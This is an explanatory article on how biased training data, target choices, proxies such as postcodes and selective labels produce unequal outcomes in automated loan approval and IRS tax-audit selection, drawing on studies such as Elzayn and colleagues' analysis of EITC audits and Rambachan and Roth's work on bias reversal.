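# How training data passes bias into automated loan, tax and border decisions

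## How a decision system learns from past records and what counts as bias

Lenders, tax authorities, customs services and border agencies must decide which of many people and shipments to let through and which to refuse, audit or search. Many now use a program for part of this work, which turns recorded facts about each case into a score. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, defines the lending version as a system that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction.

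Many tax administrations use artificial intelligence. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 44 of 80 reported some use of it. Researchers at the University of Antwerp found that 24 of the 27 tax administrations in the European Union used it, mostly for enforcement. Both figures appear in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* by Aslett, González and colleagues (2024), a technical note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). There is also a decent case for such systems. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than human judgement.

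A program that derives its rule from past decisions can reproduce whatever was wrong with those decisions. It then does so for every applicant, even if nobody involved meant any harm.

### Rules written by hand and rules learned from records

Some programs follow rules that officials wrote line by line. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, uses such a program to charge late-filing penalties. If a taxpayer who owes a return has not filed it by 31 January, the program imposes a £100 penalty and sends a notice. Tax evasion is harder to catch with such a rule, as Nathwani (2024) explains in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). No official could list every sign of evasion, and the importance of a sign may vary from one return to the next. So the builders of a learned system give the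 computer many past cases and an objective, and use a statistical procedure to find which facts tend to go with evasion.

Tax and customs offices began using hand-written rules decades ago and have invested heavily in learned ones since the 2010s. Aslett and colleagues note that current systems combine the two, and both appear in the cases below. A hand-written rule can be as unfair as a learned one, but somebody wrote it and other people can read it, whereas a learned system may have no specific line that makes it unfair.

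### How builders make a scoring system

Suppose a lender wants to automate its decisions on small loans. The system's builders first choose a target, the quantity the system should predict. The target could be whether a customer will default within two years or whether an experienced loan officer would have approved the application, and these can produce very different systems. The choice depends only on the lender's purposes, since the textbook's *Introduction* calls creditworthiness a construct that came out of the business of extending credit, not a property that people have or lack. It also treats mistakes in defining the target as especially serious, because a biased target definition is guaranteed to bias the predictions, while a biased definition of another attribute may not bias them.

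Next the builders collect training data, the past records the system learns its rule from. Each record needs a label for the recorded outcome, such as "defaulted" or "repaid" for a loan, or "fraud found" or "nothing found" for a tax return. The builders also choose the inputs, which are the recorded facts about a person or shipment that the system may use. For a loan, these might be income, existing debts and postcode. Durham's police in England, for example, trained a model of reoffending on more than 100,000 custody events over five years, with 34 inputs for each, according to *Algorithms in decision-making*, a 2018 report by a UK House of Commons committee.

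The builders then fit the model, using a procedure that adjusts the weight on each input until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. With a single input, fitting can be as simple as calculating a percentage. If 62 of every 100 past applicants from a postcode got a loan, the model gives every new applicant from there a score of 62%. Next, the builders check the model on past records they kept out of the training.

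To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a cut-off above which the lender approves the loan. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it can't be settled by data alone. Once the system is in use, the population it scores will slowly change, so the builders retrain it from time to time on newer records. Some of those records will result from the system's own earlier decisions, which is how a feedback loop starts.

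Some fraud detection uses no labels and instead looks for cases that differ from the rest. *Introduction* reports that this method has especially high error rates for minority groups. It gives the example of Google, Facebook and other companies, which tried to block users with uncommon names because they presumed the names were fake. That presumption is misleading in a culture where many people have unique names.

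### Three faults in the records

Skewed data over-represent some groups or have labels that reflect past unequal treatment. For example, Nathwani notes that police in the United States have arrested Black Americans for marijuana offences more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at about the same rate. A model that uses arrests to measure crime will learn this difference in policing as if it were a difference in conduct.

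Truncated data is missing whole classes of cases. A lender knows how its borrowers repaid but has no such record for the applicants it turned away. Selective labels are outcomes that exist only where an earlier decision approved the case or selected it.

Data are incomplete when they contain little or poor information about some people. A tax authority may have millions of returns and still have almost no data on people who have low incomes or work in the informal sector. Nathwani points out that the size of the dataset does not help, because it includes too few of these taxpayers for the model to learn what is normal among them.

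### Three meanings of bias

People who argue about whether a system is biased are often using the word in different senses.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if on average it misses the true value in one direction. A model that predicts that 5% of the borrowers in a loan portfolio will default when 10% do is statistically biased, and a lender can establish this without knowing the borrowers' race or sex.

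In public debate, "bias" usually refers to unequal results between groups. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that in many US cities a Black resident was less than half as likely as a white resident to live in an area with the service. Amazon answered that it had chosen the areas on grounds of cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Both the finding and Amazon's explanation can be true. *Introduction*, which describes the case, notes that a system favouring postcodes that end in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry, so a difference in results is not enough to count as bias. It also matters whether the difference does harm and whether anything justifies it. Aslett and colleagues define bias as prejudice, of a human or a system, that *unjustifiably* favours or disfavours individuals and groups.

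Unlawful discrimination is narrower, and its limits depend on the place and the date. Courts and regulators commonly distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the regulation that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) had contained an "effects test" since 1977. Under that test a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026 and now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability at all. The change took effect on 21 July.

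The new text, CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, still forbids lenders to consider race or sex. It forbids a neutral criterion only if that criterion stands in for a protected trait and somebody designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people because of that trait. Lawsuits may change this. Fair-housing groups and two technical firms sued in May, and briefing in their case runs into January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. A second suit followed on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written by Rouzer (2026) for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. States also make their own rules. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the mortgage industry has asked a federal court to strike down, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's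 new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). For now, a lending model might satisfy the federal credit rule and fail a state one.

Germany's equal treatment act covers employers, landlords and private sellers but exempts public bodies, which would include a tax office. Sombetzki adds in *How and why algorithms discriminate*, an explainer from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that the act does not account for data that can stand in for a protected trait. An employer's system is not allowed to reject applicants for their age, but it could pick out older applicants by their years of work experience.

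### Measuring unequal results

A small invented table is enough to define the usual measures of bias. Groups A and B each send a lender 500 applications. In each group, 400 applicants would repay and 100 would default. Loan officers decide which applications to approve. Suppose someone could find out whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender normally cannot do.

| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
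|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Group B | 270 | 30 | 130 | 70 |

The approval rate is the share of applicants who get the loan. It is 80% for group A (400 of 500) and 60% for group B (300 of 500). The disparate-impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 60/80, or 0.75. If the rates were equal, the ratio would be 1.

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged. In lending, the flag is a refusal, so the false positives are the applicants whom the officers refused but who would have repaid. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who would have repaid. It was 10% in group A (40 of 400) and 32.5% in group B (130 of 400), so a reliable applicant from group B was more than three times as likely to be refused as one from group A.

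A risk score is calibrated if the predicted risk matches the actual rate, so that about 10% of cases given a 10% risk have the outcome. If the officers had given every application they approved a 10% risk and every one they refused a 60% risk, the 10% figure would be correct for both groups, since 40 of 400 borrowers in A and 30 of 300 in B defaulted. The 60% figure would be correct for A, where 60 of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, but far too high for B, where 70 of 200, or 35%, would have.

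These measures have to be calculated separately for each group, because a model that is wrong in 5% of cases overall may be wrong far more often for a small minority. A system also cannot always do well on every measure at once. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a calibrated score will produce unequal error rates.

### How a postcode can carry the bias

The lender now wants a model that decides as its officers did, so the label is the officers' decision to approve or refuse. Trying to be fair, the builders delete the group from the records and keep postcode as the only input. Ninety per cent of group B and 10% of group A live in postcode 1. Everyone else lives in postcode 2. The officers had approved 80% of A and 60% of B in each postcode.

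| | Approved from A | Approved from B | All approved | Score the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 40 of 50 | 270 of 450 | 310 of 500 | 62% |
| Postcode 2 | 360 of 450 | 30 of 50 | 390 of 500 | 78% |

Each group's average score follows from where its members live. For A it is 0.1 × 62 + 0.9 × 78, or 76.4%. For B it is 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 78, or 63.6%. The model scores A almost 13 points higher, even though it never had the group as an input. This gap is smaller than the officers' own, which was 20 points.

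Then the lender sets the cut-off at 70%. Everyone in postcode 2 gets a loan and everyone in postcode 1 is refused, so the system approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The disparate-impact ratio drops from 0.75 under the officers to 0.11. The 50 members of group A who live in postcode 1 also lose their chance of a loan.

So removing the group label barely reduces the bias. If the builders had left the label in, the model would have learned rates of 80% for A and 60% for B, and the same cut-off would have approved everyone in A and no one in B. Without the label, 90% of A and 10% of B were approved.

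The cut-off caused the rest of the harm. The officers approved some people in postcode 1 and rejected others, but with the cut-off all 500 get the same decision, so a 16-point difference in score determines who gets a loan. Any cut-off between 62% and 78% has this effect. At 60% the lender would approve everybody, which would remove the gap but leave the model with no purpose.

A statistician would find nothing wrong with the scores, because they exactly match the past approvals in each postcode. It is less clear whether the lender has broken the law. If it chose to use postcodes in good faith, the revised federal credit rule would probably not prohibit this, though the old effects test might have.

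The postcode in this example is a proxy, an input that carries information about another trait. Real systems tend to have many proxies. A witness told the UK Parliament committee that models predicting the outcome of US criminal trials still used proxies for race, such as postcodes, after their developers had removed race from the inputs. Durham's police removed a postcode field from their model amid concern that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas. Removing every proxy is rarely an option, because many are also relevant to the decision. *Introduction* gives the example of a programming job, where the age at which someone began to program is correlated with gender, but years of practice matter for the work.

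Changing the model's target would have helped more than deleting inputs. The two groups repay equally well, so if repayment also does not vary by postcode, a model trained on everyone's actual repayment would have scored both postcodes at 80%.

### Where bias can enter

Aslett and colleagues name four places where bias can sit: the training data, the design of the algorithm, the outcomes (where inputs interact in ways nobody expected) and the feedback. The IFS paper takes over four causes from the Commons committee: inappropriate data, too little data, correlation that passes for causation, and development teams that do not resemble the population. Neither list gives the target or the cut-off an entry of its own, and the postcode example suggests that both deserve one. Set out by the steps of building and running a system, the entry points are these:

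1. Target: the builders predict something easy to record, such as arrests or past approvals, in place of what they want to know.
2. Records: the training data are skewed, truncated or incomplete.
3. Inputs: a proxy lets a deleted trait back in.
4. Fitting: a small group supplies too few cases, and the model applies the majority's pattern to it.
5. Cut-off: a modest gap in scores becomes a large gap in decisions.
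6. Use: the people the system scores differ from those in the records, or come to differ as the population changes.
7. Retraining: the system's own decisions return as labels.

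## Choosing what to predict: tax audits in the United States

A tax authority that wants a model to pick returns for audit must first decide which errors the model should predict. This choice of target can lead to more audits of one racial group even if the records are accurate and contain nothing about race. The best-documented case comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared how often the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers and traced much of the difference to the choice of target. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, and published a journal version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

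### A credit for low-paid workers and audits by letter

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a worker owes, the government pays the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014 a worker could get at most $496 without children and $6,143 with three or more, so the amount depends heavily on who counts as the worker's child. The child must be a permitted type of relative, live with the claimant for more than half the year and usually be under 19 (under 24 for a full-time student).

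People often get the rules of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) wrong. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports an improper payment rate of 32% for 2022 and notes that many of the wrong claims are honest mistakes. In recent years, about 40% or more of the IRS's audits of individuals have been of returns that claim the EITC. This high share dates back to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement.

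The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits (94% in 2014) by letter. It asks for proof, for instance that a child lived with the claimant, and generally disallows the claim if no answer arrives in time. In about two thirds of cases, it also withholds the refund until the audit is over. A disallowed credit may therefore mean only that the claimant didn't answer a letter. Elzayn and colleagues point out that failing to reply doesn't prove a claim was wrong and is more common among Black taxpayers.

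In 2014, a program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns without a human reviewer. It combines rules with risk scores, and draws on the return itself and on other government records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions. The program does not use race as an input, and the IRS does not record it.

### Three taxpayers and two targets

Suppose three people claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and the IRS has time to audit only one of them. Alma claimed a nephew who lived with her for only five months. Boris, a self-employed builder with two children, left most of his income off his return and earns too much to qualify. Carol correctly claimed her daughter but forgot to report some pay from a second job.

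| | Overclaimed credit | Other unpaid tax | Total | Rank by credit | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Boris | $1,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | $1,200 | $600 | $1,800 | 2 | 3 |

A model that perfectly predicts overclaimed credit ranks Alma first for audit and Boris last, while one that perfectly predicts all unpaid tax ranks Boris first. Both rankings are correct and use the same returns. But if people in Alma's position are more often Black than people in Boris's, the choice of what to predict affects how many Black taxpayers the IRS audits.

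### The difference in audit rates

Elzayn and colleagues had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. Because such estimates are imperfect, they calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one of which should come out too low and the other too high.

On the low estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The high estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Both gaps are larger than the audit rate for the whole population, which was 0.54%. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, and they cite a working paper that confirmed the difference among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

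In the researchers' preferred calculation, about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. More than two thirds arises because the IRS audits Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, although other ways of splitting the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the gap was between 0.10 and 0.18 percentage points.

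The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, where the audit rate for Black men was over four percentage points higher than for other men. Almost the whole gap came from audits by letter. In face-to-face audits, the two groups' rates were roughly equal.

### Simulating the choice of target

Black claimants tended to underreport by larger amounts, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate. When the researchers compared claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, they found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every band.

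To find out why, the researchers needed to know the true errors on returns that the IRS would not normally have audited. Ordinary audits couldn't show this because they produce only selective labels. But each year the IRS audits a random sample of returns, almost line by line, for research. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and used the ones that involved the EITC.

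They weighted these returns to represent the whole population of claimants. Then they ranked the returns by a chosen target and simulated audits from the top down until they had covered 1.45% of claims, the real audit rate for the EITC. Finally, they calculated the share of each group selected for audit.

They tried two targets. The first was the amount of overclaimed refundable credits, which meant the EITC and two others. The second was all underreported tax, whatever its source. For each target they ran one version that ranked returns by the true amounts, which no tax authority could do in practice, and another that used a model's predictions from information available before an audit. The version with true amounts shows the effect of the target alone, without any prediction errors. These are the results on the low estimate:

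| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Even a rule with perfect knowledge selected Black claimants for audit at nearly twice the rate of others when its target was overclaimed credits. When the target was all underreported tax, it selected them at less than half the rate of others. Both gaps were larger when the rule used predictions instead. The number of audits was the same in every case.

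The reversal occurs because a rule that picks 1.45% of returns depends almost entirely on the most extreme cases. Although Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, the claimants who underreported the very largest sums were disproportionately not Black.

Neither target produces equal audit rates. The second target moves the burden of audits rather than reducing it, but it moves it to the people who owe the most. The case for the first target is a policy judgement that the government should be especially careful about money it pays out.

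A model can also be trained to predict either whether a taxpayer underreported tax or how much. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an article on an earlier version of the study, emphasized this choice. In that version, a model that looked for any underreporting of at least $100 picked more Black taxpayers, and one that predicted the amount picked fewer. In the 2024 version, the effect depended on the type of error. Counting cases rather than dollars raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was all underreported tax, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits. The choice between cases and dollars therefore does not seem to explain the gap in actual audit rates.

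The best-known earlier case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that predicted patients' medical costs to estimate their medical needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were.

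### Who each target picks, and what the audits cost

An overclaimed credit cannot exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no such limit. Auditing by the second target therefore selects more people like Boris, who earn well but hide so much of their business income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. Of the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% had underreported business income and 27% claimed an ineligible dependent. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 27% had underreported business income and 80% claimed an ineligible dependent.

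The two kinds of error occur at different rates among Black claimants and other claimants. On the low estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants had claimed an ineligible dependent, compared with 16.3% of others. 0.05% of Black claimants were among the top 1% of business-income underreporters, compared with 0.21% of others.

Elzayn and colleagues did not study why the errors differ, but they suggest that family structure contributes. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and the rules prevent someone who lives with an unmarried partner from claiming the partner's child, even if they help support the child. Congress wrote those rules, but it does not require the IRS to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting.

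The second target leads to much more expensive audits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS switched to the second target and kept the number of audits the same, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33.

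Audits chosen using the second target would also find more underreported tax. In the simulations that used predictions, the average audited return had $10,164 of underreported tax under the second target and $5,952 under the first, a difference of about $4,200 for an extra cost of around $310. The researchers conclude that the IRS could reduce the racial gap without giving up efficiency.

This holds only if the IRS can pay for the more expensive audits. With a fixed budget, the same averages suggest that the first target would find more money. A thousand dollars of staff time would buy about 30 audits under the first target, which would find roughly $178,000, but only about three under the second, which would find around $29,000. A list that short would contain the worst cases, so each audit would find more than the average, but probably not six times as much. These are the amounts auditors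 would propose, before any appeals or collection.

Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first. They suggest that it could later make business-income audits cheaper by doing more of them by letter. They also ran the simulation with the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income left unchanged. The second target then picked more Black claimants than before, but the gap was still smaller than under the real system. So the IRS could get some of the improvement without changing its mix of cheap and expensive audits.

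### Records that predict less well for Black fathers

The choice of target does not explain the whole gap among EITC claimants. The actual gap was 1.96 percentage points on the low estimate. The rule with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits produced a gap of 1.08 points, and the model that had to predict them produced a gap of 1.75 points. Prediction errors therefore seem to add to the gap that the target creates.

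A false positive here is a return that the model picked although its overclaim was not among the largest. The model made this mistake with 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others. It also missed 82% of the large overclaims by non-Black claimants, compared with 72% of those by Black claimants. Both kinds of error shift audits towards Black claimants.

The researchers then tested a real IRS measure that predicts whether a taxpayer has claimed an ineligible child against the results of the random audits. Among taxpayers whose claims were sound, the measure wrongly flagged 5% of Black taxpayers and 3% of others. It missed 76% of the bad claims by Black taxpayers and 84% of those by others.

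Incomplete data is one likely cause of the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The mother's information is missing in around 15% of cases for both Black claimants and others, but the father's is missing for 53.6% of Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of others'. A Black father who claims his own child is therefore more likely to lack a record confirming the relationship, which fits with the especially wide gap among unmarried men with dependents.

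Better inputs might narrow the racial gap even if the IRS kept its prediction target. Elzayn and colleagues removed six of the 20 most important inputs to their own model because they were distributed very unevenly between the two groups. At the real audit rate, the new model performed about as well as the original and had a substantially smaller racial gap. They do not claim that the IRS would get the same result by removing the same inputs, since its model is different.

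### What the secrecy leaves open

The IRS keeps its selection rule confidential so that taxpayers cannot learn how to avoid an audit. It shared information about the rule with members of the research team but did not let them publish the details. The simulations are therefore a substitute for the real system, and the evidence that what that system predicts causes the gap is indirect.

There are three main pieces of evidence. Public documents say the Dependent Database is meant to find people who are not eligible for refundable credits. The simulated model with that target produced a gap close to the real one. The IRS's actual audits were strongly associated with predicted credit overclaims, but much less strongly with predicted total underreporting. A different rule could in principle produce the same pattern, but it would have to fit all three pieces of evidence.

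Income, family type and the use of a paid tax preparer explain only part of the gap among claimants. When the researchers adjusted for all three together, the gap fell from 1.96 points to 1.42. Deliberate unequal treatment is also unlikely, since software picks most EITC audits and has no information about race. The researchers cannot rule it out for people with higher incomes, because staff may help choose those audits.

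The study compares only Black taxpayers with everyone else. It does not cover how auditors treat people once an audit has begun, or whether changing the prediction target would encourage more people to cheat on their tax credits.

### The IRS's response and the cuts of 2025

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency did not and would not consider race when choosing whom to audit, but that he was "deeply concerned" by the findings. The IRS's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. According to L.A. Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers*, Werfel also wrote that the IRS was evaluating changing its target, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims".

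In September the IRS (2023) promised to make substantially fewer letter audits of the EITC and three other refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. This would spare many people an audit but would not by itself change the target. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and kept the same mix, the rates would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others, and the ratio would not change. The latest returns in the study are from 2018, so it cannot show what happened to the gap after the promise.

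Then the IRS lost much of the staff it would need for more complex audits. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), an article on a Treasury watchdog's findings, reports that about 27% of audit and collection staff left between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Revenue from audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025. The cuts make it harder to switch to the second target, which would require auditors to examine business income more often.

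The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and has since hired more than 4,000 people, but Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that its headcount has hardly changed since the cuts.

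The IRS plans to make up for some of this with AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists 126 active AI projects at the IRS as of June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were already in operation. In most of them, the AI gives a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides what to do. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

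In the staff cuts, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team responsible for AI governance lost more than three quarters of its staff. Officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean less data on audit outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models reliably or retrain old ones when tax law changes.

In May 2025 the same Treasury watchdog found that the IRS's existing selection models had led to a high percentage of audits that made no change to the tax owed, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Officials now expect AI to find better audit targets with fewer staff, but they have not published a comprehensive plan, The Accountant reported in September 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new models will look for overclaimed credits or for all unpaid tax.

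## Loan models trained only on approved borrowers

The IRS can compare the returns it chose to audit with a random sample. Few lenders have such a sample, because a lender can find out whether people repay only by giving them a loan. The 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, show how many outcomes are missing. The version in *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating risk from such records, has 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 refused applications. Nobody knows whether the refused loans, 86% of those applied for, would have been repaid.

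Lenders also have no repayment data on approved applicants who turn the loan down. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, notes that some applicants in its own data did this.

A lender trains its model on the people it approved and then uses it on everyone who applies. The training data are therefore truncated, and their labels are selective.

### What the lender wants to know and what it can see

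Let X stand for the recorded facts about an applicant, A for the lender's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and Y for default. The lender wants to know P(Y | X), the probability that an applicant with record X would default if they got the loan. Its data only give it P(Y | X, A = 1), the probability among applicants with that record whom it approved. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, split the first probability into two parts:

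P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X) + P(Y | X, A = 0) × P(A = 0 | X)

The risk for everyone with record X is the average of the risk among those approved and the risk among those refused, weighted by the size of each group. The lender can work out every term except P(Y | X, A = 0), the risk among the people it refused.

This gap does no harm if the lender based its decisions on X alone. Approved and refused applicants with the same record would then default at the same rate, and statisticians would call the refused applicants' outcomes "missing at random". The gap does harm when approval depended on something outside X that affects repayment. Banasik and Crook give the example of a court judgment for debt. Staff may refuse anyone who has one, so the judgment never becomes an input to the next model.

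Suppose 1,000 people with identical records apply for a loan. A loan officer meets them all, and 400 make a good impression. The officer is a fairly good judge of people, since 5% of these 400 would default, compared with 25% of the other 600. If all 1,000 received loans, 20 + 150 = 170 would default, or 17%. But if the officer approves only the 400, the data will contain 20 defaults in 400 loans, or 5%.

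Data on more approved borrowers would not correct the error, because a million of them would also produce a figure of 5%. If the lender replaces the officer with a model, the model gives all 1,000 applicants a 5% risk of default. The lender then approves them all, expecting 50 defaults, and gets 170.

### People the lender almost never approved

A model can also go wrong when the lender used only recorded facts. In another of Banasik and Crook's examples, the lender refused every unemployed applicant, so the data include no unemployed borrowers and the model cannot learn how unemployment affects repayment.

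With inputs like income or time in a job, the model has to extrapolate beyond the range of approved borrowers. Suppose a lender approved nobody with less than two years in their job. Among its borrowers, 8% of those with six years default, 10% of those with four years and 12% of those with two. A straight line through these points predicts 14% for someone who has just started work. But the lender's data are also compatible with a true figure of 30%, if risk climbs steeply among new starters, or 7%, if many of them are newly qualified nurses.

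A lender learns little more about a group's risk from a handful of approvals than it would from none. Suppose it approved only four applicants from a group whose members have a 10% risk of default. The observed default rate can't be 10%. There is a 66% chance that none of the four defaults, which would make the observed rate 0%, and otherwise it is at least 25%.

The loan officer's records made applicants look too safe, but extrapolation can make people look either too safe or too risky. A lender that adds a safety margin for everyone it used to refuse will therefore be wrong about some of them.

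### How prejudice can make a group look safer

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that a model trained only on approved borrowers can favor a group that the loan officer was prejudiced against. An officer who dislikes a group will approve only its most impressive applicants. These people repay unusually well, so the model overestimates how well the rest of the group would repay.

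To see this in numbers, take two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 applicants like the ones above. All 2,000 have the same records apart from their group. The officer approves everyone in group A but only the 400 impressive applicants in group B. The true risk is 17% in both groups. What a model learns depends on how its builders train it:

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
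| Default among approved borrowers, with group as an input | 17% | 5% |
| Default among approved borrowers, without group as an input | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| The officer's refusals | 0% | 60% |
| Default, with every refusal counted as a default | 17% | 62% |

With the first method and a cut-off at 10%, the lender would approve all of group B and none of group A. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". They claim that the model becomes more favourable to a group as the officer's prejudice against it increases. That group can still fare worse overall if its recorded facts indicate a higher risk.

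The argument depends on three conditions. The data must show repayment only for approved applicants. The officer must know something useful about applicants that is not in the records. And the officer must hold group B to a higher standard out of prejudice, but still rank the members of each group correctly.

In the last two rows of the table, the reversal fails because the builders chose a different label. A model that predicts the officer's decisions inherits the prejudice, as the postcode model did earlier, and so does a model that counts refused applicants as defaulters. The reversal can also fail if the repayment labels are unfair, for example if staff overlook late payments by group A but record them for group B. The theorem does not apply to a kind of applicant the lender never approved.

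Leaving group membership out of the inputs changes nothing if the other inputs reveal it completely. If they reveal it only in part, Rambachan and Roth show that the effect can be in either direction. This matters in lending because US credit rules forbid lenders to consider race or sex, so an American lender could not lawfully use the model in the first row of the table.

Rambachan and Roth also warn that other kinds of discrimination may lead to different results. Suppose the officer can judge applicants from group A but not from group B, and so approves the 400 impressive applicants from A and a random 400 from B. The approval rate is 40% for both groups, but the approved borrowers from A default at 5% and those from B at 17%. Group B therefore looks more than three times as risky, even though the two groups are equally safe.

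The evidence for bias reversal comes from a simulation with police records. Rambachan and Roth took data on searches in New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013 and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. They then discarded half of the searches in ways that imitated different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice against Black people grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that predicted who would be searched put more of them in that half. This confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but the simulation does not measure how often real loan officers behave as the mechanism requires.

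### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have tried for decades to fill the gap with reject inference. It has five main approaches, and the 1,000 applicants with a true risk of 17% are a convenient test for each.

Reweighting makes some approved borrowers count for more. The builders estimate each borrower's chance of approval and weight the borrower by one divided by that chance. In an example from *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019), a borrower who had a 20% chance of approval gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, to stand in for four similar people whom the lender turned away. This assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same record repay equally well, which is false in the loan officer's case. Each of the 400 borrowers there gets a weight of 2.5, which brings the total to 1,000, but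 the estimated risk is still 5%. Reweighting also cannot represent people who had no chance of approval. Mancisidor and colleagues reviewed the tests of this method and found none with a significant improvement.

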